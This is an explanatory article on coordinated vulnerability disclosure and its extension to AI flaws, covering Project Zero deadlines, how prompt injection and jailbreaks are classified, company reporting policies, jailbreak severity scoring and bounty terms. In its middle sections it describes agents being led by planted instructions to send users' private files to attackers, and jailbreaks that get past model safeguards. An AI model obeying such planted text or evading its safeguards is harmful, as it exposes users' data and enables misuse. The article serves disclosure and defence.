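# Vulnerability disclosure for AI systems, and publication on company blogs

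## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual procedure for handling security flaws in software. The person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then makes the flaw public. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a security property the system should have, for example by reading private files or taking over the machine. The procedure was developed for ordinary software, but AI companies now encounter it when outsiders report flaws in their models and when the companies use those models to find flaws in other people's software.

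When a company has found a serious flaw in software it does not own and has a blog post about it ready, accepted practice is to write to the owner before publishing. The company gives the owner enough detail to reproduce the flaw, allows time for a fix, and shows the owner a draft of the post. It can still publish on its own blog, once the fix is out or a deadline it set at the start has passed.

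### Who takes part

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) is the fullest description of the practice. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped people who find vulnerabilities work with software makers since 1988, published the guide and still revises it online.

The finder is the person or organisation that discovers the flaw. The code owner is whoever can change the faulty software, whether a large company or a few volunteers who maintain an open-source project. Security people tend to call both "vendors". The firms that build the software into their own products, and everyone who runs it, are downstream of the owner. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, is an optional go-between who passes reports along and helps to set a publication date. A finder might call on a coordinator when the owner does not answer, when the two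 are in dispute, or when the same flaw affects many firms' products.

The roles often overlap. *Understanding CVD*, a chapter of CERT/CC's guide, lists the finder and the person who files the report separately, although they are often the same person. CERT/CC says it has played all five of the roles it lists. A company that trains AI models can easily be the finder in one case and the code owner in the next.

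Downstream firms have the most awkward position. They depend on the owner for the fix, but their customers may need to switch something off in the meantime. ISO's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014), the first edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 29147, acknowledges that a firm may, by warning its customers, reveal the flaw before the owner can deal with it.

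### From discovery to publication

After finding a flaw, researchers report it privately to the software's owner. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, describes its process in a set of published answers that it has kept up to date, Project Zero (2019). The team sends a detailed technical description to the owner's official security contact and states in the same message when it will publish. Such reports often include a proof of concept, which is working code or input that demonstrates the flaw. A leaked report would therefore give attackers a head start, so both sides keep it secret until publication, an arrangement called an embargo. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, even organisations that the flaw affects, because in its experience wider sharing leads to a greater risk of leaks and slower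 patches.

The owner then acknowledges the report. In the 2014 standard, ISO recommended doing so within seven calendar days. A second edition replaced that text in 2018. Next, the owner tries to reproduce the flaw under the conditions the finder described. At this stage the owner also judges how severe the flaw is, looks for other products that share it, and tells the finder the result.

Sometimes the owner decides that the report does not describe a vulnerability, or decides not to issue a fix. Project Zero then publishes the technical details with the label "WontFix", because it considers a bug that the owner does not treat as a security problem to be an ordinary bug, and people discuss ordinary bugs in the open. An owner who dismisses a report too quickly therefore loses the embargo. The team says that owners' assessments have improved markedly under this approach.

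If the flaw is real, the owner writes a fix and tests that it removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. The finder can also help with the fix. Project Zero's researchers often propose a patch themselves, and on several occasions they have helped the owner correct a first patch that was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

Before release, the flaw should also have an identifier, usually a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) ID, a number meant to be unique worldwide. The CVE Project at MITRE, an American non-profit, issues these numbers, and so do many large software makers that MITRE has authorised. Many organisations learn what to patch from scanning tools, which draw on public databases that rely largely on CVE IDs. CERT/CC's *Public Awareness* advises owners to get an ID for every flaw they fix, because a fix without one can go unnoticed.

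The operator of an online service releases a fix to every user by installing it on its own machines. If the software runs on other people's machines, its owner can only make a patch available and ask users to install it. The time between the patch's release and its installation is the patch gap. Owners sometimes widen it by issuing what CERT/CC calls a silent fix, a patch whose release notes leave out the vulnerability. Installing patches takes effort, and users tend to put it off when they do not know it is urgent.

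The last step is to publish the details. CERT/CC finds it helpful to circulate a draft first, at least between the finder and the owner, so that they can correct each other's mistakes, agree on how much to reveal and who gets the credit, and avoid surprises. CERT/CC notes in *Publishing* that the two often then publish at nearly the same time. The same page distinguishes between information that is public and information that has been publicised. A one-line comment in an open-source repository can make a flaw public without any system administrator hearing of it. If the aim is to get people to install the fix, somebody has to draw attention to it, which a well-read company blog does quite well.

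Publication is the finder's last step, but most users install the fix only afterward. Publication usually follows the fix, but if attackers are already using a flaw, the owner may issue a warning before a fix exists. Where an attack could endanger lives, CERT/CC accepts that the parties may withhold the details indefinitely, until patching or obsolescence has reduced the number of vulnerable systems. It considers such a decision valid only while there is no sign that attackers know of the flaw.

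Finders have fewer obligations in coordinated disclosure than newcomers tend to expect. CERT/CC says that its guide is not a standard and that it has no authority to endorse one way of doing things. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147, which Britain adopted as BSI's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is for software makers "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure", and it includes a disclosure timeline only among the optional elements of a maker's policy. The 2014 edition contains an expectation that finders will try to inform the owner or a coordinator, followed immediately by an acknowledgement that some will not. A finder's duties are mostly custom, enforced mainly by the opinion of other people in the field.

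### How the practice came about

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between two positions, both of which still have supporters. The first is secrecy. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* lists motives for it that include protecting trade secrets, avoiding bad press, and hoping that attackers will not discover undisclosed flaws. Some finders share that hope. It is hard to tell how well secrecy works because the flaws stay hidden.

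Full disclosure was a reaction to it. A finder who follows this approach publishes everything at once, usually with proof-of-concept code, and gives the owner little or no warning. Supporters believe that customers who know about a flaw can defend themselves and put pressure on the owner, and that other researchers can check the finding. Many open-source projects also handle their own security flaws in the open so that more people can review the fix.

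CERT/CC reports that, between these positions, most makers and researchers of traditional software "settled into a reasonable rhythm" in which the owner gets some time before the finder publishes. Various people then tried to codify this practice. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal proposed a "Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process" in 2002, and the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US government, followed with a framework in 2004. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how the owner receives reports and publishes advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the owner's internal work between those two steps. An ISO working draft, *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, is due to replace the 2019 edition of 30111.

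Coordinated disclosure was previously called "responsible disclosure", a term that each side used against the other. Owners called it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders called it irresponsible to take so long over the patch. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* prefers "coordinated" because the older term carries this value judgement, and numerous other organisations have made the same choice. The older term was still in use in August 2025, when it appeared in the first sentence of Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025).

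"Coordinated disclosure" has two meanings. Project Zero uses the term narrowly, for an arrangement in which nobody publishes before the fix, so the owner decides when publication happens. Its researchers worked that way for more than a decade before the team existed, but many fixes took over six months, and some owners never fixed the flaw. The team concluded that owners needed a deadline they did not control. CERT/CC uses a broader definition, now the more common one, which includes private reports with a fixed deadline. A software maker who complains that a finder "broke coordinated disclosure" may have the narrow meaning in mind, so it is worth checking which one is meant before taking sides.

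### A worked example of a deadline

The best-known deadline is Project Zero's, which other teams copy. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* mentions Facebook's internal researchers among those who adopted a similar window in 2020. From 2021 to November 2026, Project Zero followed a rule known as 90+30. The owner had 90 days from the report to make a fix available. Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, or on day 90 if the owner had not made one available by then.

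Suppose Project Zero reports a flaw on 2 March 2026, and the owner releases a fix on day 47, 18 April. Users then have 30 days to install it before Project Zero publishes the details on day 77, 18 May. This example comes from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, with calendar dates added. If the fix took until day 83, 24 May, Project Zero would publish the details on day 113, 23 June. If there were no fix, it would publish them on day 90, 31 May.

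If an owner was going to miss the 90-day deadline but could deliver a fix by day 104, they could ask for a grace period, and publication then moved to day 120. For flaws that attackers were already using, the deadline was seven days instead of 90. The finder and owner could also agree to publish earlier.

Project Zero added the extra 30 days after trying a simpler policy in 2020, under which it published details on day 90 regardless of when the fix arrived. The team reasoned that an owner who wanted users to have more time to install a patch would ship it sooner. Willis (2021), announcing the change for Project Zero, reported that owners had not sped up much and kept objecting to the release of details before most users had the patch. The team therefore split the period into time for the owner to produce a patch and time for users to install it.

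Owners rarely let the deadline pass. By the end of July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline and had published 95 of them (about 4.5%) without an available patch. Most of the owners are well-resourced software makers with strong reason to take Project Zero seriously, so I would not expect a small open-source project facing an unknown researcher to do as well.

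The 90+30 rule is no longer in force. On 13 November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team now publishes details 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, and that this window will shorten in 2027 and 2028. If the owner fixes a flaw before day 60, the details now come out later than they would have under the old rule. After a fix on day 47, for example, the team now waits until day 90 to publish.

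### Venue, order and detail

The finder of a flaw makes three separate choices about disclosure: where to publish, whether to tell the owner before the public and how far in advance, and how much detail to give. Arguments about a disclosure often confuse these choices.

Custom places few limits on where a finder publishes a vulnerability. CERT/CC's list of ordinary ways to disclose one starts with a blog post by the finder, ahead of security mailing lists and advisories from the owner. An older web edition of the guide specifically mentions that finders may put the advisory in "a personal or company blog". Project Zero, which belongs to one of the largest companies in the world, presents its research on its own blog. CERT/CC lists timing, level of detail and audience as the points on which people in the field disagree. A public blog and a public mailing list have the same potential audience,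 so choosing one over the other doesn't resolve any of those disagreements.

Still, a company blog is not a completely neutral venue, because the company alone decides what to publish and when, and it may want the publicity. CERT/CC warns about vulnerabilities promoted with brand names and marketing. The branding doesn't make a flaw more dangerous, but the attention can force the affected system's owners to prioritize it over other work. Sharing a draft with the owners before publication addresses some of these problems.

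The custom strictly requires a company to report a flaw to the owner and wait for the fix before publishing the details. The company can then post a long technical account on its blog. Sending the same account to a respected mailing list on the day it first contacts the owner would break the custom, even though no blog is involved.

Disclosures vary in how much detail they give. The least detailed announce only that a flaw exists. According to Schneier on Security, Project Zero began doing this in July 2025, within a week of each report, naming the owner and the product and giving the report date and the deadline. The team had told the owner first but published some information before the fix, so the order of these steps alone does not settle whether a post is acceptable. In what CERT/CC calls limited disclosure, users learn enough to protect themselves, but the finder withholds the proof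 of concept to slow attackers down. The most detailed disclosures include full technical details and working code. CERT/CC points out that a report too vague to make anyone act has failed at its purpose, however safe it may be.

The company with the finished blog post can therefore check whether the system's owner has been notified and had time to respond, and whether the post contains more than users need at this stage.

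### Models and weights

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the software, and AI systems complicate that assumption. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training produces. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a developer usually cannot trace a fault to a particular weight the way a programmer can trace one to a line of code.

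A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and people use it over the internet. It resembles what the 2014 standard calls an online service, which users "do not install, manage, or deploy". The operator can change the model for everyone at once, although one name may cover several versions and products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in different families, versions and modes, and which people reach through a website, a programming interface, or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. A developer who receives a report needs to know which of these the finder was using.

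An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, copy and modify, is more like software that runs on users' own machines. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot update the copies people already have, so the patch gap may never close.

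## What counts as a reportable flaw in an AI system

A finder who reports a fault in an AI system needs to know whether the developer will accept it as something to repair. The test for ordinary software is fairly settled. The CVE Project counts a fault as a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Confidentiality means only the right people can read the data, integrity means nobody can change the system or its data without permission, and availability means the system keeps working for the people who need it.

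Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) quote that definition in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* and argue that it leaves out many of the problems people report in AI models. The wider term "AI flaw" covers vulnerabilities, failures of a model's safeguards, and other harmful behaviour. The software definition fits some faults much better than others.

### Four faults compared

The easiest case is a bug in the code that loads a model. Models are distributed as files, and some file formats can hold instructions as well as weights. A loading program without proper safeguards may run instructions planted by an attacker, letting the attacker read or change other things on the machine. That breaks both confidentiality and integrity, and the finder can get a CVE ID for it as for any other software bug. Cattell and colleagues point to existing CVEs in NumPy, TensorFlow and PyTorch, software packages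 that many AI systems depend on. The bug is also easy to reproduce, because the same file normally has the same effect every time.

Prompt injection is a little harder to classify. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as reading email or running other programs. It receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can plant an instruction in a web page or message that the agent will read. If the agent follows it and sends the user's private files to the attacker, that is a breach of confidentiality. Such flaws can also receive CVEs, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has had several. CVEs for hosted services were rare in 2024. The classification also depends heavily on what the agent can access. The same instruction may do no harm in a simple chatbot, and Microsoft's reward programme excluded prompt injections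 unless they exposed other users' privileged information.

Reproducing the leak takes more work because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the planted instruction works one time in twenty, and each run is independent. A developer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing (0.95 to the tenth power) and may close the report as a false alarm, even though attackers can keep trying. The developer would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, and the model version. If the developer has since changed a hosted model, outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.

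A jailbreak fits the software definition badly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes it as a workaround that wraps a forbidden request in extra content so that the model answers anyway. The user has read nobody else's data and changed nothing outside the conversation. The jailbreak arguably breaks the integrity of the safeguards, but any serious harm falls on third parties if the user later misuses the answer. A jailbreak therefore seems unlikely to receive a CVE unless it also gives the user access to data or tools they have no right to.

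The precedents from older AI filters are inconsistent. Researchers found that they could build a copy of a model in Proofpoint's email security system by collecting enough of its scores, and the finding received a CVE. Others found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector. That bypass never received a CVE, although CERT/CC published a note about it.

Jailbreaks also succeed only some of the time, but testers can measure how often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a model's safeguards break in one attempt. In November 2026, the figure for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

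A model can produce biased or false output without an attacker. If a hiring model marks down applicants from one group, it may be working exactly as its developer built it. None of the three security properties is clearly broken, so there is no basis for a CVE. A single bad output is easy to show but proves little, since people expect models to make some mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, even thousands of missed emails may call only for an update to the training data, but an easy, repeatable way around the filter is worth reporting. With bias, the flaw is a pattern across many outputs, so the finder has to show that the examples are a fair sample, which often only the developer has the data to check.

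### Whether AI flaws need a category of their own

Cattell and colleagues propose a procedure called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behavior that falls outside the intent and scope the developer set for the model. The developer's own documentation thus becomes the standard for judging a report.

The first component is a fuller model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. It would cover the whole system, including any filters around the model, and state the system's intent and scope. The intent is what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. One sample statement commits an image generator to showing people in particular careers at the demographic rates of the United States, which a finder could test. The scope statement lists known problems that the developer will not or cannot fix within the next year.

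The finder submits a set of inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the model card. The developer may also reject a report because the examples are a skewed sample. The finder can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which can examine data too sensitive to show the finder. Software would automatically rerun the examples to confirm the flaw and to test later versions, because a flaw can return when the developer retrains the model.

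An obvious worry is that developers write their own model cards. Meta published an extensive one for Llama 2, but the French company Mistral's card for its base model was so sparse that the procedure would have been hard to apply. Cattell and colleagues address this with a "common use" clause, which brings a task into scope once enough people use a general-purpose model for it, whether or not the developer had that task in mind. They do not say how many people are enough. They planned to try the procedure at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference in 2024, with model cards, statistically valid reports, responses from developers and a panel to settle disputes.

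The opposing view is that only the outcome matters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) set out both sides in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. If private data leaks, the company should fix the leak, whether the attacker used a database query or a planted prompt. On harmful content, they note that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop correcting the spelling in abusive messages. On this view, AI has changed what the public expects companies to prevent, but not what counts as a security flaw.

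The outcome test handles the loading bug and the leaking agent well, and a separate category for them would add little except a second queue. Under the same test, jailbreaks and bias are mostly not security flaws, so people who find these problems have nowhere to report them, even though the problems are real. The case for a new category is strongest for these faults, and a company can create one for them without moving its ordinary vulnerabilities into it.

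### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues also looked for the vulnerability reporting rules of 264 AI companies, which they took from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found documents for 168 of them. From the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they extracted 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the method, two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of them then labelled the rest. The team also used archived copies of the policies to trace changes since 2018.

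The researchers sorted the companies into three profiles:

- Proactive (46 companies): these say how to report AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, invite such reports and give detailed rules. Another 29 add AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, direct AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- Silent (115): these accept vulnerability reports, but their own policies do not address AI.
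- Restrictive (103): these either refuse AI reports or have no reporting channel.

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading label, because only seven of the 103 refused AI reports outright. The other 96 had no channel that the researchers could find. A company may still accept reports of AI flaws if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy, yet it had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

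Among the policies that did mention AI, coverage varied greatly by type of flaw. The table shows how often these policies listed some of the main types as in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | What it means | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data access | Reaching data that belongs to someone else | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | Doing things without the necessary permission | 8 | 0 |
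| Model extraction | Copying a model by studying its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | Corrupting the data that a model learns from | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | Planting instructions for a model to follow | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | Producing offensive, misleading or unsafe content | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | Getting past a model's safeguards | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | Presenting false statements as fact | 1 | 6 |

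The counts are small, so a few new policies could change the proportions. Still, the pattern fits the outcome view. Companies accept flaws that threaten data or permissions, and are most likely to exclude hallucinations and jailbreaks.

Eight companies excluded flaws because the finder could not show enough impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five cited poor reproducibility. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent fully. OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

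That last argument has some theoretical support. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. But ordinary software will always have vulnerabilities too, and its owners still fix the ones people report. AI developers can sometimes fix individual jailbreaks as well, even if they can't prevent all of them. After a June 2026 report about its Claude Fable 5 model, for example, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

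Company policies also lagged behind research and real incidents. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The first policy to mention AI, from Tripadvisor in December 2018, excluded it. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of companies accepted reports about them.

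The researchers are right to be cautious about the lag. Companies may have accepted AI reports under general rules or dealt with the problems internally, and the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which may overrepresent misinformation relative to less visible security failures. Their data also stops in August 2025, and some companies have since widened their terms.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

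A company that accepts jailbreak reports has to decide which ones to deal with first. For ordinary vulnerabilities, companies usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a similar system, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it doesn't apply to biased output or help with chemical weapons.

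An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
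- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The total gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, Anthropic cannot lower the provisional level but can raise it, for example because no repair is likely soon or because the model revealed a serious unknown vulnerability in widely used software.

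Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging software Log4j. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, it has the maximum CVSS score of 10, and about a tenth of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in November 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would count as severe. If a jailbroken model found it today, the output would be essentially the same, but the level would be zero because the vulnerability is public and every scanner detects it.

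Publication can therefore raise or lower the score. Publishing a jailbreak technique raises its discoverability score and may raise its severity, while publishing the software vulnerability that the jailbroken model found reduces the capability gain from the jailbreak. Anyone quoting a CJS level should also give the assessment date.

Resilient Cyber points out that the four axes omit where the model is running. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's live systems. CVSS scores have a similar gap, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using them to set patching deadlines for the federal government.

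### Who does the grading, and against what

The most common objection to the draft is that Anthropic would be grading jailbreaks of its own models and has a commercial reason to prefer low grades. Resilient Cyber compares this to software makers running their own scoring systems, and argues that a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, should take charge instead. Its author has a stake in this as a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, which people from Anthropic and NIST also helped found. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave draws on experience of testing models for several developers before release. He reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

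A developer's low estimate of a flaw's risk can still be right. Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic considered it a borderline case of routine defensive work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings. She too described the prompts as supporting defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CNAS instead concluded from the episode that the US government needs its own predictable process for judging how much risk a jailbreak poses.

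Self-assessment is also common in ordinary software, where many makers issue CVE IDs for their own products. A finder who disagrees with one of those makers can appeal, ultimately to MITRE, but Anthropic's draft describes no appeal process. The rule against lowering a provisional level helps only a little, because whoever scores the four axes sets that level.

The latest proposal would share the grading among more companies. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. A common scale would make it harder for one company to invent criteria that suit itself, but the companies being graded would still have written the scale.

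Outsiders can check some of the grades. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, the safety non-profit that Gleave leads, tested four models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Tests like this help assess ease of weaponization, but capability gain is harder to check from outside because it depends on a judgement about what attackers could already do.

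The second objection also applies to that judgement. Anthropic measures capability gain against tools that are already widely available, including other AI models. If a competitor releases a model that does the same thing with weaker safeguards, the score falls even though nobody has fixed the flaw. The scores of every developer's findings could fall in this way as models across the industry become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same problem in assessing a model's overall risk. The Forum left open whether to use a fixed baseline or a moving one. A fixed baseline gives consistent results but may penalise a careful developer when others are careless, while a moving one keeps up with events but may allow a gradual escalation that the Forum calls "risk creep".

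The moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix this week, since an attacker gains little from a jailbroken model if a free scanner gives the same result. But it is a poor measure of whether the safeguards work, because in the Log4Shell example they fail just as badly in both years. It may also penalise careful finders. The safest way to demonstrate a jailbreak is on an old, well-known vulnerability, but that demonstration shows no capability gain and could end the scoring at CJS-0, even if the same technique would work on something new. A developer could reduce both problems by recording how often the safeguards failed and which tools it used as the baseline, so that later readers can tell whether a flaw was repaired or only scored lower because the baseline changed.

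## How AI flaws are reported, and what stops researchers reporting them

A jailbreak report must reach the right people at a developer before they can grade it. Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and it gets weapons instructions out of models from three companies. If this were an ordinary software flaw, she could send the same report to all three. But one company may have no channel for reporting jailbreaks, and another may run a programme that admits only researchers it has chosen. If she joins that programme, its terms may stop her from warning the third company.

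### Finding a channel that accepts the report

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws before building their own, FLARE-AI, and found that many of the researchers they consulted didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers add to the confusion by keeping two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The bug bounty terms that Anthropic posted in May 2026 direct jailbreak reports to one address, while its *Voluntary commitments* page gives another.

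Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and most of the large AI developers' bounties are for ordinary software vulnerabilities. TechTarget reported that when OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, the content of model prompts and responses was "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further, verifiable effect on security. Anthropic's current bounty also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack in its vulnerability programme and directs the fourth, content violations, elsewhere.

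In March, OpenAI (2026) filled part of the gap by launching a second public bounty, for safety and abuse problems that do not meet the definition of a vulnerability. It covers, for example, prompt injections that make a user's agent leak private data. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

To qualify, a prompt injection must also work at least half the time. This threshold protects OpenAI's staff from reports they cannot reproduce, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous an injection is. A planted instruction that succeeds one time in twenty does not qualify, yet an attacker who plants it where twenty agents will read it has a 64% chance of at least one success.

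The other large developers offer less. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, and his co-author Gleave reported in August 2026 that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that users can mark an answer as unsafe, but get no acknowledgement, or report it as illegal in their country, with no guarantee of action. Neither form has a place to describe the jailbreak method, which an engineer would need to know to block it. SpaceXAI refers model problems to an email address, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply from it in 2025.

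### What the terms allow

For ordinary vulnerabilities, OpenAI and Anthropic follow something close to normal practice. In its *CVE assignment policy*, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, asks the finder to keep the details private while it fixes the flaw, and then works out a disclosure timeline with them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports just as quickly, and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish, asking only to coordinate the timing.

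Under Anthropic's bounty terms, a finder may not reveal even the existence of a vulnerability until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. Anthropic sets no deadline for giving that confirmation, though it also tells finders to follow the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the programme. A finder who accepts these terms gives up the power to set a publication deadline of the kind Google's Project Zero uses.

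The programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks have the strictest terms. OpenAI rewards universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required participants to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted.

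| Programme | What it accepts | Who may report | When they may publish | Whether they may tell other developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, security | Software vulnerabilities | Anyone | After a fix, on an agreed timeline | OpenAI asks them not to share details during the repair |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | The NDA covers all findings | Unclear |
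| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure | Anyone not under US sanctions | After written confirmation | Yes, about similar flaws in those developers' services |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | Universal jailbreaks | Invited researchers | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | Once they have coordinated the timing | Yes |

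Rewards also favour ordinary security vulnerabilities. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November that the midpoints of OpenAI's reward ranges for medium, high and critical security findings had more than quadrupled on average. The new maximum is over three times what OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

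Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes have very different terms. The closed one covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards Anthropic had not yet released. The company said it limited the number of participants so that it could give timely feedback. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants may not discuss "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without express consent.

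The open programme began after the US government's intervention over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne when it put the model back into service. The programme doesn't pay researchers, but it requires no NDA. They can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to any other developer it affects.

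Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the government's intervention, Anthropic badly needed a credible way to receive reports of cyber jailbreaks, and nothing similar had happened with biology. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two differently. A software owner can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model reveals, but there is no patch for instructions on making a pathogen more dangerous, and they can't be taken back from anyone who has them.

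That reason justifies secrecy about the model's answers and the full prompts. It less clearly justifies hiding that a jailbreak existed or how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. Telling other developers matters most for safety, because a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another's model.

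The two authors say that anyone outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving these weapons. This is slightly overstated for Anthropic, whose bug bounty page gives an email address for jailbreaks of any kind. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media or other public forums. But Anthropic does not make clear whether the three-day acknowledgement or the legal protection in its bounty terms applies to jailbreaks sent by email.

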